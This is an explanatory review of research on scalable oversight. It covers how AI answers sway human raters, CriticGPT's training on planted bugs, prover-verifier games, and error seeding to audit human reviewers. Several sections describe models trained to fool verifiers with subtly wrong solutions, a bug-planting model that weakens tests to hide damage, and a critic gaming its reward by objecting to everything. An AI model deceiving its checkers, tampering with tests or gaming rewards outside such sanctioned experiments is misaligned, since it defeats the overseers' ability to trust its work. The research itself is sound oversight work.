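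| Training material | Caption score | Preferred the corrected caption |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' critiques after a second person checked them | 18.2 | 89.8% |
| Experts' critiques before that check | 14.8 | 73.1% |
| Critiques with the fix deleted | 13.4 | 67.2% |
| Critiques by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had seen the video | 12.7 | 62.0% |
| Critiques with a necessary correction removed | 12.5 | 56.6% |
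| Critiques with a wrong correction inserted | 12.1 | 47.1% |
| Finished captions only, with no critiques | 12.0 | 50.9% |

In captioning, the model did about as well with critiques that had wrong corrections inserted as it did with no critiques. Deleting the correction also made its performance considerably worse, which is a reason to ask reviewers how to fix an error as well as what it is. The ranking of the three damaged versions is weaker evidence, because the edits may not have been equally severe.

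The captioning project suggests that a flawed draft can focus a reviewer's attention when the reviewer knows the subject and can check each claim directly, in this case by rewatching the video.

### When a draft steers the reviewer

A draft can also make people less likely to correct an AI system's errors. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether a model was being deceptive, whether an agent's plan was safe and whether a claim was true.

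Some raters worked without help. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, each with a short rationale, in random order and without the model's confidence. A third group saw the question broken into parts. Google's Gemini filled in the answers it was confident about, and raters could edit them. The researchers compared the most common answer among three raters with the answer the model gave by itself.

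| | No help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| *Three candidate answers from Sonnet* | | |
| Raters right when Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Raters wrong when Sonnet was right | 24% | 16% |
| Raters' overall accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| *Pre-filled answers from Gemini* | | |
| Raters right when Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Raters wrong when Gemini was right | 22% | 11% |
| Raters' overall accuracy | 62.5% | 64.5% |

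Overall accuracy barely changed when raters had help, but they agreed with the models more often, both when the models were right and when they were wrong. Without help, raters were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all questions. When raters could see Sonnet's candidate answers, that fell to about 7%.

Offering several candidates did little to prevent this. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its candidates was right, raters who chose a listed answer picked the right one only 11% of the time on a test of detecting lies and 16% on a test of emotional understanding. They didn't know which answer Sonnet preferred, so they weren't deferring to its ranking. The rationale for the wrong answer may have been more convincing, or the raters and Sonnet may have been prone to the same mistake.

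Raters were also less likely to recognise detailed unsafe plans when they had help. Their accuracy on these plans was 89.7% without help, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with pre-filled ones. Help made them better at recognising safe plans, but an overseer might not accept missing more unsafe plans in return.

Shi and colleagues describe these as observational comparisons, so the help may not have caused all of the differences. The comparison also sometimes used model answers that raters had not seen. On two sets of questions, for instance, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when helping raters. Each kind of help used a different model, so the results can't show which kind was better.

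Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) provide better-controlled evidence in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They asked people to check factual claims in AI-written sentences and varied what an AI assistant showed them. The assistant searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence score. One group of raters had no help, and nine groups saw different parts of the assistant's work or two opposing cases. Each person was in only one group, and the groups averaged 72 people.

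The main analysis used 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. Its verdicts on these were right about 60% of the time, compared with about 69% for unaided raters. When the verdict was right, raters who saw it and the assistant's reasoning were right 84% to 86% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. But when the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters.

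Verdicts did statistically clear harm when they came with reasons or a confidence score, but not when shown alone. An argument for the wrong answer seems to be more dangerous than the wrong answer alone, as with the wrong worked solutions given to models.

Raters did best when they saw search results and quotations without any reasoning or verdict. When the assistant's hidden verdict was right, their accuracy was 79.3%, 8 percentage points higher than without help. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, against 61.5% without help, a difference small enough to be chance. The quotations may have been accurate even when the assistant drew the wrong conclusion from them, so these raters weren't necessarily resisting bad evidence.

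Another group saw two full write-ups, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. One of the two verdicts was always wrong, so this is a useful test of whether a flawed answer prompts better checking. These raters did not over-rely on the assistant, seemingly because the wrong argument was contradicted, but they were no more accurate than people without help. Jain and colleagues suggest that they may have ignored the write-ups.

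This also helps explain why the model's critiques were useful in the summary experiment. A critique gives the reader a reason to doubt an answer, whereas a verdict with reasons encourages the reader to accept one. A bad critique is therefore more likely to make a reviewer raise a false objection than overlook an error, although reviewers who rely on critiques may search less for errors on their own.

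The best form of help can change as reviewers gain experience. In a later round with people from the same pool, unaided raters were right 82.7% of the time on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the sentences where the assistant was least confident, search results and quotations no longer helped raters. Showing raters the assistant's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than raters without help.

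Reviewers' independence can be protected by having them decide before they see the AI's answer. Shi and colleagues propose testing this, and earlier research on AI-assisted decisions suggests that it can reduce over-reliance on the AI. But reviewers who decide first may then give too little weight to a correct answer, as happened in the life-expectancy experiments.

An overseer could instead collect the human and AI answers separately and choose between them. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was high and otherwise used the majority vote of raters who had seen the evidence. This method was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Shi and colleagues had less success on a wider range of tasks. Always choosing correctly between Sonnet and unaided raters would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. But across 260 combinations of dataset,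 confidence measure and human–AI pairing, even the selection rules that did best on the test questions averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources. The raters' independent answers contained many useful corrections, but the rules didn't reliably identify them.

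## Training critics on planted errors

Planted errors can help train a critic even if they don't help anyone think, provided the critic also learns to find naturally occurring ones. The standard example is CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained to review code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024).

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

The researchers started with real requests to ChatGPT and the Python code it wrote in reply. For each piece of code, a paid contractor did four things:

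1. Edit the code to insert a subtle bug.
2. Describe the bug as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's work.
3. Run an existing critic on the altered code three times and check that it misses the bug at least once. If it doesn't, make the bug trickier.
4. Compare four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made from the contractor's own description.

In one example, a function should return several separate empty lists. The contractor changes it to return the same list several times. The output looks identical, but anything added to one list now appears in all of them.

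The third step made the bugs noticeably harder to find, even though OpenAI didn't strictly enforce it. During the project, OpenAI also twice replaced the critic that contractors had to fool, so some later bugs had to get past an early version of CriticGPT.

Contractors rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it mentioned the planted bug, whether it missed anything severe, whether it invented a problem, and how good it was overall. The researchers used the overall rankings to train a reward model, which predicts how highly a person would rank a critique. They then trained the critic with reinforcement learning, in which it wrote many critiques and became more likely to produce ones like those the reward model scored highly.

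### Why a known bug helps

A contractor who compares two critiques of ordinary code has to work out whether the code is faulty, whether each objection is sound, and whether both critiques missed something worse. They may prefer a confident critique full of obscure claims because of its style. If the contractor planted a bug, they can at least see immediately which critiques mention it.

Contractors agreed with each other more about whether a critique mentioned the known bug than about any other quality. They also agreed more about which of two critiques was better when they had a description of a planted bug. More consistent rankings give the reward model a clearer pattern to learn. Planting a bug also guarantees something to find, whereas many ordinary answers have no serious flaw.

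To test whether planting errors mattered, McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on comparisons of critiques of unmodified code. These critics did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. This is the most direct evidence that planted errors make a better critic, but it is thin. GPT-4 scored the test in place of human raters, and the researchers give no figures and limit the finding to the amount of computation they had.

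They suspect that the critics did worse because contractors agreed less about critiques of unmodified code, which made the reward model worse. But the altered code also contained more bugs, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having more bugs from the effect of knowing where they are. Training a third critic on natural bugs that someone had already found and described would have helped separate the two.

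### What CriticGPT caught

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught far more of the planted bugs that researchers had held out of training than human reviewers did. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' low catch rate mainly to writing short reviews, then to unfamiliarity with particular code libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

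The natural bugs came from code written by ChatGPT that an earlier reviewer had marked down for a clear fault. CriticGPT's lead was smaller on these bugs.

| Comparison on natural bugs | How often raters preferred the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT against an unaided person | 62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% |
| A person with CriticGPT against an unaided person | 60.4% |

A person had already caught each of these natural bugs, so they were easier to find and less severe than the planted ones. That probably explains part of the smaller lead, since human reviewers did better on them. It also means the test doesn't measure performance on natural errors that people miss.

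In another experiment, CriticGPT reviewed many ChatGPT training answers that an annotator had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor looked at the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found something that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second annotator rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

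The two percentages aren't quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had objected to, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers generally. Some contractors may also have accepted a false objection. A critic that steers reviewers towards the worst answers is still useful, even if it does nothing else. But about three-quarters of CriticGPT's objections did not convince a contractor that the answer had a serious flaw.

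CriticGPT might also have learned to spot signs of tampering instead of bugs, as an audience member at Leike's talk had feared. To check, the researchers trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small classifiers struggled, and larger ones did better. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time, so they weren't relying only on the same signs as the classifier.

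CriticGPT still specialised somewhat in planted bugs. It learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among them, and it improved on ChatGPT more for planted bugs than for natural ones. But it had higher precision and recall on natural bugs than a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training.

### Finding more errors without inventing them

A critic that makes more comments is more likely to catch a real bug, but also more likely to make a false claim. McAleese and colleagues found that models which invented more bugs also caught more real ones. They developed a search method called Force Sampling Beam Search to control this trade-off.

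The method makes the critic start by quoting part of the code, which commits it to finding something to say about that part. The critic writes four versions, and the reward model picks the best two. The critic then extends each of these in four ways, again starting with a quotation, and repeats the process until it has done four rounds. This produces 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 critiques, from which the method picks the one with the highest value of

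reward-model score + *b* × number of comments.

A larger bonus *b* per comment makes the critic object more readily. Suppose a critique with two comments scores 2.0 and one with five comments scores 1.4 before the bonus is added. With a bonus of 0.1, the short critique scores higher, 2.2 to 1.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the long one scores higher, 2.9 to 2.6. A developer can change *b* to make the critic more cautious or more thorough without retraining it. The standard setting produced about four comments per critique.

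Pairing the critic with a person worked better than any setting of the bonus. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote reviews about as thorough as the critic's own, with fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. They mostly kept or deleted the critic's comments and seldom added their own, so they mainly filtered out false objections. Reviewers of summaries had similarly mostly adopted a model's critiques when they could.

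McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance is best for training other models, because finding out would mean running the whole training process separately for each setting. OpenAI later chose different balances for different purposes. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a code reviewer that can search an entire codebase and run programs, and report that CriticGPT itself "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". When the checker helps to train a code-writing model, they put recall first and tolerate false alarms. When developers read the comments, they put precision first, since people stop using a noisy reviewer. By their rule, a comment is worth making if

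*P*(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

is above zero. If a real bug would waste an hour, reading a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10, the reviewer should speak up when it is at least 22% sure. For a bug that would waste only 10 minutes, it should be more than 75% sure.

By October 2025 this reviewer was handling over 100,000 code changes a day from outside OpenAI, and authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. *Comprehension Audits* reports that no leading AI company has a documented scalable oversight method in production, but this reviewer is arguably a counterexample. Trębacz and colleagues don't mention planted bugs in their account of its training, so it is not evidence for planting errors.

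### What CriticGPT's results leave open

The programs in the CriticGPT experiments were short, and most of the bugs were each confined to one place in the code, but real faults can be spread across many lines. The critic still often invented problems, and according to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), these sometimes led trainers to label answers wrongly.

McAleese and colleagues also assumed that catching more bugs leads to better training data and so to better models, but they didn't test this by training a model on the improved ratings. Critics might replace the random mistakes of many reviewers with one consistent bias, which a model in training could learn to exploit.

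One experiment measured whether critiques helped people reach the right judgement. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard competition problem, one that passed all the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not help them significantly. The researchers think the critic was at a disadvantage, because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a correct solution while the critic had only one attempt at each critique. The result deserves more attention because scalable oversight is meant for problems like these.

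### Letting models plant the errors

Hiring people to write bugs is slow, and people may not make the same mistakes as a model. McAleese and colleagues therefore suggested training models to plant the bugs. Another OpenAI team soon built such a model while trying to make models' solutions easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large "prover" to write solutions to grade-school maths problems and a much smaller "verifier" to score them.

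In each round, the verifier first learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The prover then gets a random role, either helpful or "sneaky". In both roles it should write a solution that the verifier scores highly, but the solution should be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky one. A solution that scores below its batch's average gets a reward of −1. If it scores above the average, the reward is its score minus the average when its correctness matches the role, and the negative of that amount when it doesn't. The next verifier trains on both the old and new solutions.

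The verifier took longer to fool in later rounds. The researchers also trained separate attackers to test it. When the verifier's initial training had used a hundredth as much computation as the prover's, no attacker fooled it within 8,000 training steps after the first round. A verifier with a thousandth as much remained vulnerable to some attacks until the fourth round. Training became unstable with an even smaller verifier, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust.

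The sneaky solutions also went from containing several obvious mistakes to often having a single subtle slip, such as turning a sentence into the wrong equation. In a pilot study, people working under time pressure got worse at spotting these errors from round to round, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that the study had design flaws. They suggest using the sneaky prover to plant errors for critics to train on. Their verifier only gives a score, so it can't show how well that would work.

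The game did make correct solutions easier to follow. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI pits AI models against each other*, people made nearly twice as many errors when judging solutions from a model trained only to be correct as when judging the helpful prover's. But the helpful prover solved about 60% of problems correctly, while the other model solved 80%. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid most of this loss of accuracy by leaving the solver unchanged and training a second model to rewrite its solutions. Accuracy was 57.0% before rewriting and 56.9% after, while their version of the original game reached 22.3%. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

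*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to a model that writes critiques. It started with two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model. One copy, the sneaky generator, turns a correct step from a maths solution into a wrong one. The other, the critic, reads the solution up to that step and explains whether the step is right. The critic gets a reward of +1 for catching a planted error and −1 for missing it, and the generator gets the opposite. Half of the critic's training examples are correct steps, so it can't score well by calling every step wrong.

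A changed step isn't necessarily wrong, so the researchers needed a way to check each planted error without people. They had a solver model finish the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. They kept the pair only if the original step led to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered step never did. Under the full method, up to 33.6% of the generator's steps made the solver fail. The figure was only 12.1% when the researchers stopped penalising the generator for steps that didn't make the solver fail.

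On ProcessBench, where people have labelled steps in models' solutions as right or wrong, the critic's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 77.7% over two rounds. Two other tests used PRM800K, which also contains labelled maths steps, and DeltaBench, which contains steps from the much longer reasoning of models such as DeepSeek-R1.

| | Wrong steps caught | Right steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| *PRM800K* | | |
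| Before self-play | 74.2% | 67.8% |
| After one round | 86.1% | 59.4% |
| After two rounds | 76.9% | 74.8% |
| *DeltaBench* | | |
| Before self-play | 64.0% | 45.9% |
| After one round | 49.3% | 68.4% |
| After two rounds | 52.8% | 68.2% |

On PRM800K, the critic caught more errors after the first round but also raised more false objections, and the second round undid most of both changes. On DeltaBench, the critic caught fewer errors at the end than at the start, and its average score rose only because it objected to fewer correct steps. Practice on planted errors seems to have improved this critic's calibration more than its ability to find errors.

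The generator and critic also had to be fairly evenly matched. After one round, the generator fooled the new critic only 13.2% of the time, and training on those contests lowered the critic's ProcessBench accuracy from 76.8% to 72.0%. The 77.7% result came from matching the improved generator against the original critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time.

The researchers then used the critic to guide other models on MATH500, having the model rewrite any step the critic rejected. This is close to the original question of whether critiques lead to better answers, and comparing the results with majority voting over five independent attempts tests it fairly.

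| Model solving the problems | Alone | Majority vote | With the critic | Critic and vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.0% | 55.6% | 54.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 78.0% | 82.0% | 83.0% | 85.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 87.7% | 92.2% | 92.3% | 94.0% |

By itself, the critic was about as useful as voting. Using both worked best, but that also took the most computation.

### Planted bugs for coding agents

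Much of the recent work on planted errors trains models to repair code rather than critique it. Code suits this because running the tests shows whether a planted bug breaks anything and whether a repair works.

In Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, a single model learns both to plant bugs and to fix them. In its planting role, it breaks a real codebase and weakens the existing tests so that they no longer reveal the damage. Automatic checks confirm that the bug makes tests fail and that every altered file contributes to it. In its repairing role, the model sees the tests that the code should pass and tries to make it pass them. If *s* is the share of repair attempts that succeed, the reward for planting the bug is

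- 1 − 1.8 · *s* if some attempts succeed and others fail,
- −0.8 if all succeed or all fail,
- −1 if the bug fails the automatic checks.

The model gets a reward of 0.55 for planting a bug that it can fix a quarter of the time, and −0.35 for one it can fix three-quarters of the time. It therefore does best by planting bugs that it can barely fix.

This training raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, which test whether models can resolve real software issues. It also beat training the same model on issues that people had written or selected. Continuing to plant new bugs worked better than training only on bugs from earlier rounds. The gains are good evidence that practice on planted errors can help a model correct natural ones. But a model repairing code knows from the tests that something is wrong and what the code should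 do, information a reviewer often lacks.

The way the model was told to plant bugs affected how much the repairer learned. When Wei and colleagues just asked for a bug, the model ended up changing single lines, and the repairer learned little from these. Asking it to delete whole pieces of code or undo past changes worked better. *BugPilot* (2025) also reports that bugs planted on request were less varied and usually far simpler than real ones. It instead asks a model to add a feature and keeps the cases where the new code accidentally breaks an existing test. These errors are natural in the strict sense, since nobody asked for them, and the failed test still shows that something is wrong. In *SWE-at-Scale* (2026), a model learns to plant bugs from real repairs in reverse, starting with the fixed file and reproducing the original faulty code.

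*CyberForge* (2026) describes a system that planted 1,034 security flaws in 80 software projects and confirmed, for each flaw, that an attack worked on the altered program but not on the original. Three models trained on a teacher model's repairs of these flaws improved at patching vulnerabilities on a separate benchmark by 3.3 to 14.7 percentage points, with the largest gain from 58.0% to 72.7%. The planted flaws were all in C and C++, but the models also improved at repairs in Go, JavaScript and Python. Some of the gain may come from the teacher's methods rather than from the flaws.

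Training the model that plants bugs can make those bugs more useful, but the examples in *SWE-growth* (2026) are only suggestive. In one codebase, a teacher model fixed a bug planted by an untrained model in one of four attempts, so the student had little to copy. The teacher fixed the trained model's bug in all four attempts, and the student fixed it in two.

*BuggyMLE* (2026) shows more clearly what a model can learn from such practice. In one case, a planted line added random noise to a machine-learning program's final predictions without affecting the scores that a developer would normally check. Before training on planted bugs, a model with 9 billion parameters spent 43 turns adjusting settings and never opened the file with the bug. After training, it removed the noise by turn 6, ran the program to check, and finished in 12 turns. It also made an unnecessary change elsewhere, which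 happened to do no harm. Like the model before training, the professionals who reviewed a flawed data analysis had missed the defect in its code.

### Rewards against false objections

A critic trained on faulty work can earn high rewards simply by objecting to everything. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) reports this happening to a model that judged whether programs were correct. In its training data, 85% of the programs were wrong. When the reward depended only on the verdict, the model's reward rose while its accuracy on other programs stayed at 56% to 58%. It also largely stopped running checks, and its average number of tool uses per program fell from 4.9 to less than one.

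Most examples in CriticGPT's training data also contained a planted bug. Contractors were supposed to mark down critiques that invented problems, so a critic that objected to everything would have ranked poorly. A simple right-or-wrong reward doesn't discourage constant objections unless the trainer includes enough sound work.

Penalizing the opposite failure also has a drawback. In another experiment in *Beyond the Verdict*, the model lost half a point whenever it accepted a wrong program. The share of its accepted programs that were right rose from 83.7% to 86.7%, but it accepted only 69.0% of the right programs, down from 80.3%.

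*ReCrit* (2026) proposes a reward for models that reconsider their own answers, based on what happens to the answer:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |

The small penalty for staying wrong discourages the model from leaving errors in place without pushing it to change answers blindly. Together, the reward values make the model somewhat conservative. If the old answer has probability *p* of being right and a proposed new one has probability *r*, changing the answer gives a higher average reward only when 1.1 · *r* is greater than 1.6 · *p*, so the new answer has to be about 45% more likely to be right than the old one. A reward for accuracy alone would favour changing whenever *r* was larger than *p*.

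None of these rewards depends on the reasons a critic gives, so a critic can be rewarded for correctly judging that a proof is flawed even if it blames a sound step. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They had a model write proofs for problems drawn from a pool of 17,503, and had mathematicians score a sample of the proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. They then trained a verifier to list the flaws in a proof and predict its score. The verifier earned 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, where *s* was the true score and *s*′ the predicted one, so it could still invent flaws without losing reward if its predicted score was right.

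The researchers closed this loophole with a second critic, called a meta-verifier, that judges the verifier's critiques. They trained it on experts' ratings of whether the reported problems existed and justified the score. The verifier's reward became its accuracy score multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating, so giving a bad proof the right score could now earn nothing if the verifier had invented the reason.

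With this change, the average quality of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its predicted scores were as accurate as before. But the quality ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it, so independent expert ratings would have been more convincing.

The method works because confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one. Shao and colleagues used this to rely less on experts. They had the verifier examine each new proof many times, then used meta-verification to check every problem it reported. A proof received a low score if meta-verification confirmed enough critiques, and full marks if it confirmed none. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely, and the researchers found that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

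A model trained with the verifier's scores scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition where the best human score was 90. It used a lot of computation to write and check many proofs for each problem, so part of its success is due to search. But this kind of search depends on a verifier that can distinguish good proofs from bad ones.

### Planted or natural errors?

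DeepSeekMath-V2 shows that planting errors isn't necessary. Its verifier learned from mistakes that a model had made while trying to write correct proofs. But experts had to score the first proofs and critiques, whereas someone who plants an error can describe it with almost no extra work.

For code, running the program can replace some of the experts' work. *ExecuCritic* (2026) trains a critic on programs that a coding model has just written, including ones that fail. Running each program shows whether it works and, if not, how it fails, for instance by timing out or returning the wrong result. The critic learns to predict the verdict, to score working programs above failed ones, and to name the type of failure. But a failed test doesn't show which line is at fault or why, so the critic learns less about diagnosis from these labels than from a contractor's description of a planted bug.

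The strongest warning against relying on planted errors comes from Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They trained three small models on multiplication and Sudoku problems with worked solutions. In a fifth of the solutions, they replaced one to four steps with errors, each followed by a remark that it was a mistake and then the correct step. The models learned to write the remark and the correction, but not the error.

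The models became good at noticing planted errors but remained poor at noticing natural ones, meaning those made by a version of the model trained without planted errors. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 1.5B recognised 94% of planted errors but only 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, Gemma 3 1B recognised 83% of planted errors and 20% of natural ones. Qwen did better at multiplication, where it recognised 78% of natural errors, but it corrected only 40% of them. In a quarter of its failures, it repeated the original error.

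Unrealistic planted errors probably don't explain the difference, because Wu and colleagues studied the models' real mistakes in multiplication and imitated them. When they generated 10,000 planted errors for each place where a model had gone wrong, the model's exact mistake was among them at least 95% of the time. Both kinds of error also appeared in the model's own reply, so the blind spot that Tsui measured can't explain the difference.

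The errors were planted at random places, whereas a model's natural errors occur where something in the problem misleads it. The same thing may mislead the model again when it checks its answer. Training on a realistic mistake planted where the model would never have made it teaches the model to catch mistakes it could already detect.

This does not necessarily apply to CriticGPT or the self-play critics, which improved on natural errors. Wu and colleagues used models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, had them correct their own work, and trained them to imitate fixed corrections without reinforcement learning. Any of these choices could explain the failure. A separate critic may also make different mistakes from the model it reviews, though that advantage shrinks if both are copies of the same model.

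For now, the safest approach is probably to use natural errors wherever experts or automatic tests can label them, and to plant errors similar to the ones a model already makes. Wei and colleagues do something like the latter by turning the model's failed repairs into new bugs for it to fix. The field still lacks a direct comparison that trains two identical critics, one on planted errors and the other on the same number of natural errors with equally good descriptions, and then tests both on natural errors that people have missed.

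## Planting errors to audit human checkers

Anyone who relies on people to check AI output needs to know how many errors those people miss. One way to estimate this is to plant errors and measure the share that the checkers find. Software engineers worked out the arithmetic in the 1970s.

### Estimating how many errors remain

The method comes from counting wild animals. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, biologists catch some, tag them, release them and later make a second catch. If a fifth of the second catch has tags, the tagged fish probably make up about a fifth of the population. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report from the Polytechnic Institute of New York to the US Air Force, credits Harlan Mills with adapting this to computer programs. In his version, called error seeding, someone adds known errors to the program instead of tagging existing ones.

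Suppose someone plants 20 errors, and reviewers find 15 of them along with 30 natural errors. The reviewers caught 15/20, or 75%, of the planted errors. If they also caught 75% of the natural ones, the number of natural errors was

30 / 0.75 = 30 × 20 / 15 = 40,

so 10 remain.

The weak point is the assumption that both kinds of error are equally easy to find. If the reviewers caught only half of the natural errors, there were 60 to begin with and 30 remain, three times as many as the estimate. In general, the estimated total equals the true total multiplied by

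(catch rate for natural errors) / (catch rate for planted errors).

Here the ratio is 0.50 / 0.75, or two-thirds. Auditors can't use it to correct the estimate, because calculating it requires the catch rate for natural errors, which is what the audit is meant to measure.

Chance adds more uncertainty. A checker who catches 15 of 20 planted errors could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from about 53% to 89%, so between 4 and 26 natural errors could remain even if planted and natural errors are equally hard to catch. In an example from the 1977 report, a reviewer finds 25 of 100 errors, 20 of which were planted. If the 25 include five planted errors, the estimated total is 100, which is correct. If they include four, the estimate is 125, and if they include six, it is 83. The report recommends averaging several trials.

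Someone also has to confirm that the 30 "natural errors" are real. If ten of them were false objections, the same formula would give about 27 natural errors instead of 40.

The 1977 report also describes a version without planted errors, which it credits to M. Hyman. Two people review the same program separately, and the errors that the first one finds take the place of the planted ones. If one finds 20 errors, the other finds 25 and five appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 25 / 5 = 100. This avoids the problem of unrealistic errors, but unequal difficulty still distorts the estimate. When some errors are easy to find and others very hard, both reviewers find the easy ones, so their lists overlap heavily and the estimate is too low. When the reviewers search in different ways, their lists overlap less and the estimate is too high. For AI oversight, an estimate that is too low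 is more dangerous because it makes a program full of well-hidden errors look nearly clean.

### Manuscripts with deliberate faults

Medical journals have tested their reviewers by planting errors in papers. In a trial published in 1998, Godlee and colleagues took a paper that the *BMJ* had accepted, put eight weaknesses into it and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who sent back a report commented on an average of two weaknesses. No reviewer found more than five, and 16% found none. The trial tested whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote the paper or when they have to sign their reports, and neither made a difference.

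Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analysed a larger trial in which 607 *BMJ* reviewers were sent the same three papers during the trial. Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of academic publishing, between 418 and 522 of the reviewers reviewed each paper.

| Paper | Major errors planted | Average number found |
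|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 2.58 |
| Second | 9 | 2.71 |
| Third | 9 | 3.0 |

At these rates, the seeding formula implies that for every genuine fault a reviewer reports, two or more others go unreported. But reviewers don't always report every error they notice. Someone who has found a fatal flaw may see no point in listing the rest.

Some errors were also easier to catch than others. Reviewers most often caught a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejecting the paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. An overall catch rate doesn't show such differences between errors. It also wouldn't have shown that the professionals caught many flaws in the text of a data analysis but almost none in its code.

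Training helped only a little. The trial assigned reviewers to a workshop, a self-taught course or no training. On the next paper, the two trained groups found an average of 3.0 and 3.1 major errors, compared with 2.1 for the untrained group. Six months after the training, the researchers no longer saw a benefit. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023), which summarises ten trials of different kinds of training, cites only one comparison of error detection. In it, trained reviewers still missed nearly two-thirds of the errors, finding 3.25 of nine, compared with 2.7 for untrained reviewers. Cochrane rates this evidence as weak.

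After the training, reviewers in the two trained groups were also more likely to recommend rejection, with 92% and 84% doing so, compared with 76% of the untrained group. The trained reviewers may have become better at finding faults or just more willing to complain, and counting the planted errors they caught can't show which.

### Why people miss rare errors

Every paper in these trials contained many faults. Most people who check for danger rarely encounter any, and that makes them more likely to miss it when it is there. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes a 2005 experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%. The share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and they have also found it in radiologists and airport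 security officers.

Two things determine how many errors a checker catches. *Sensitivity* is how well the checker can tell flawed items from sound ones. The *threshold for reporting*, which psychologists call the criterion, is how suspicious an item has to look before the checker objects.

Suppose a reviewer gives each answer a suspicion score. Sound answers average 0 and flawed ones average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the averages, here 2, is the reviewer's sensitivity. The reviewer objects whenever a score exceeds the threshold. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers, 10 of which are flawed.

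| Sensitivity | Threshold | Flawed answers caught | Sound answers objected to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5 of 10 (50%) | 23 of 990 (2.3%) |
| 2 | 1 | 8 of 10 (84%) | 157 of 990 (16%) |
| 3 | 2 | 8 of 10 (84%) | 23 of 990 (2.3%) |

An audit that counted only the errors caught would rate the second and third reviewers equally. But the second is no better than the first at telling errors from correct work and only objects more often. Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 adds about 40 false objections for each extra error caught, which is too many if the errors are spelling mistakes but may be acceptable if they are sabotage.

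*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one was higher by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while their sensitivity showed no reliable change. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably. The true shift may be smaller, since small studies reported larger effects and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

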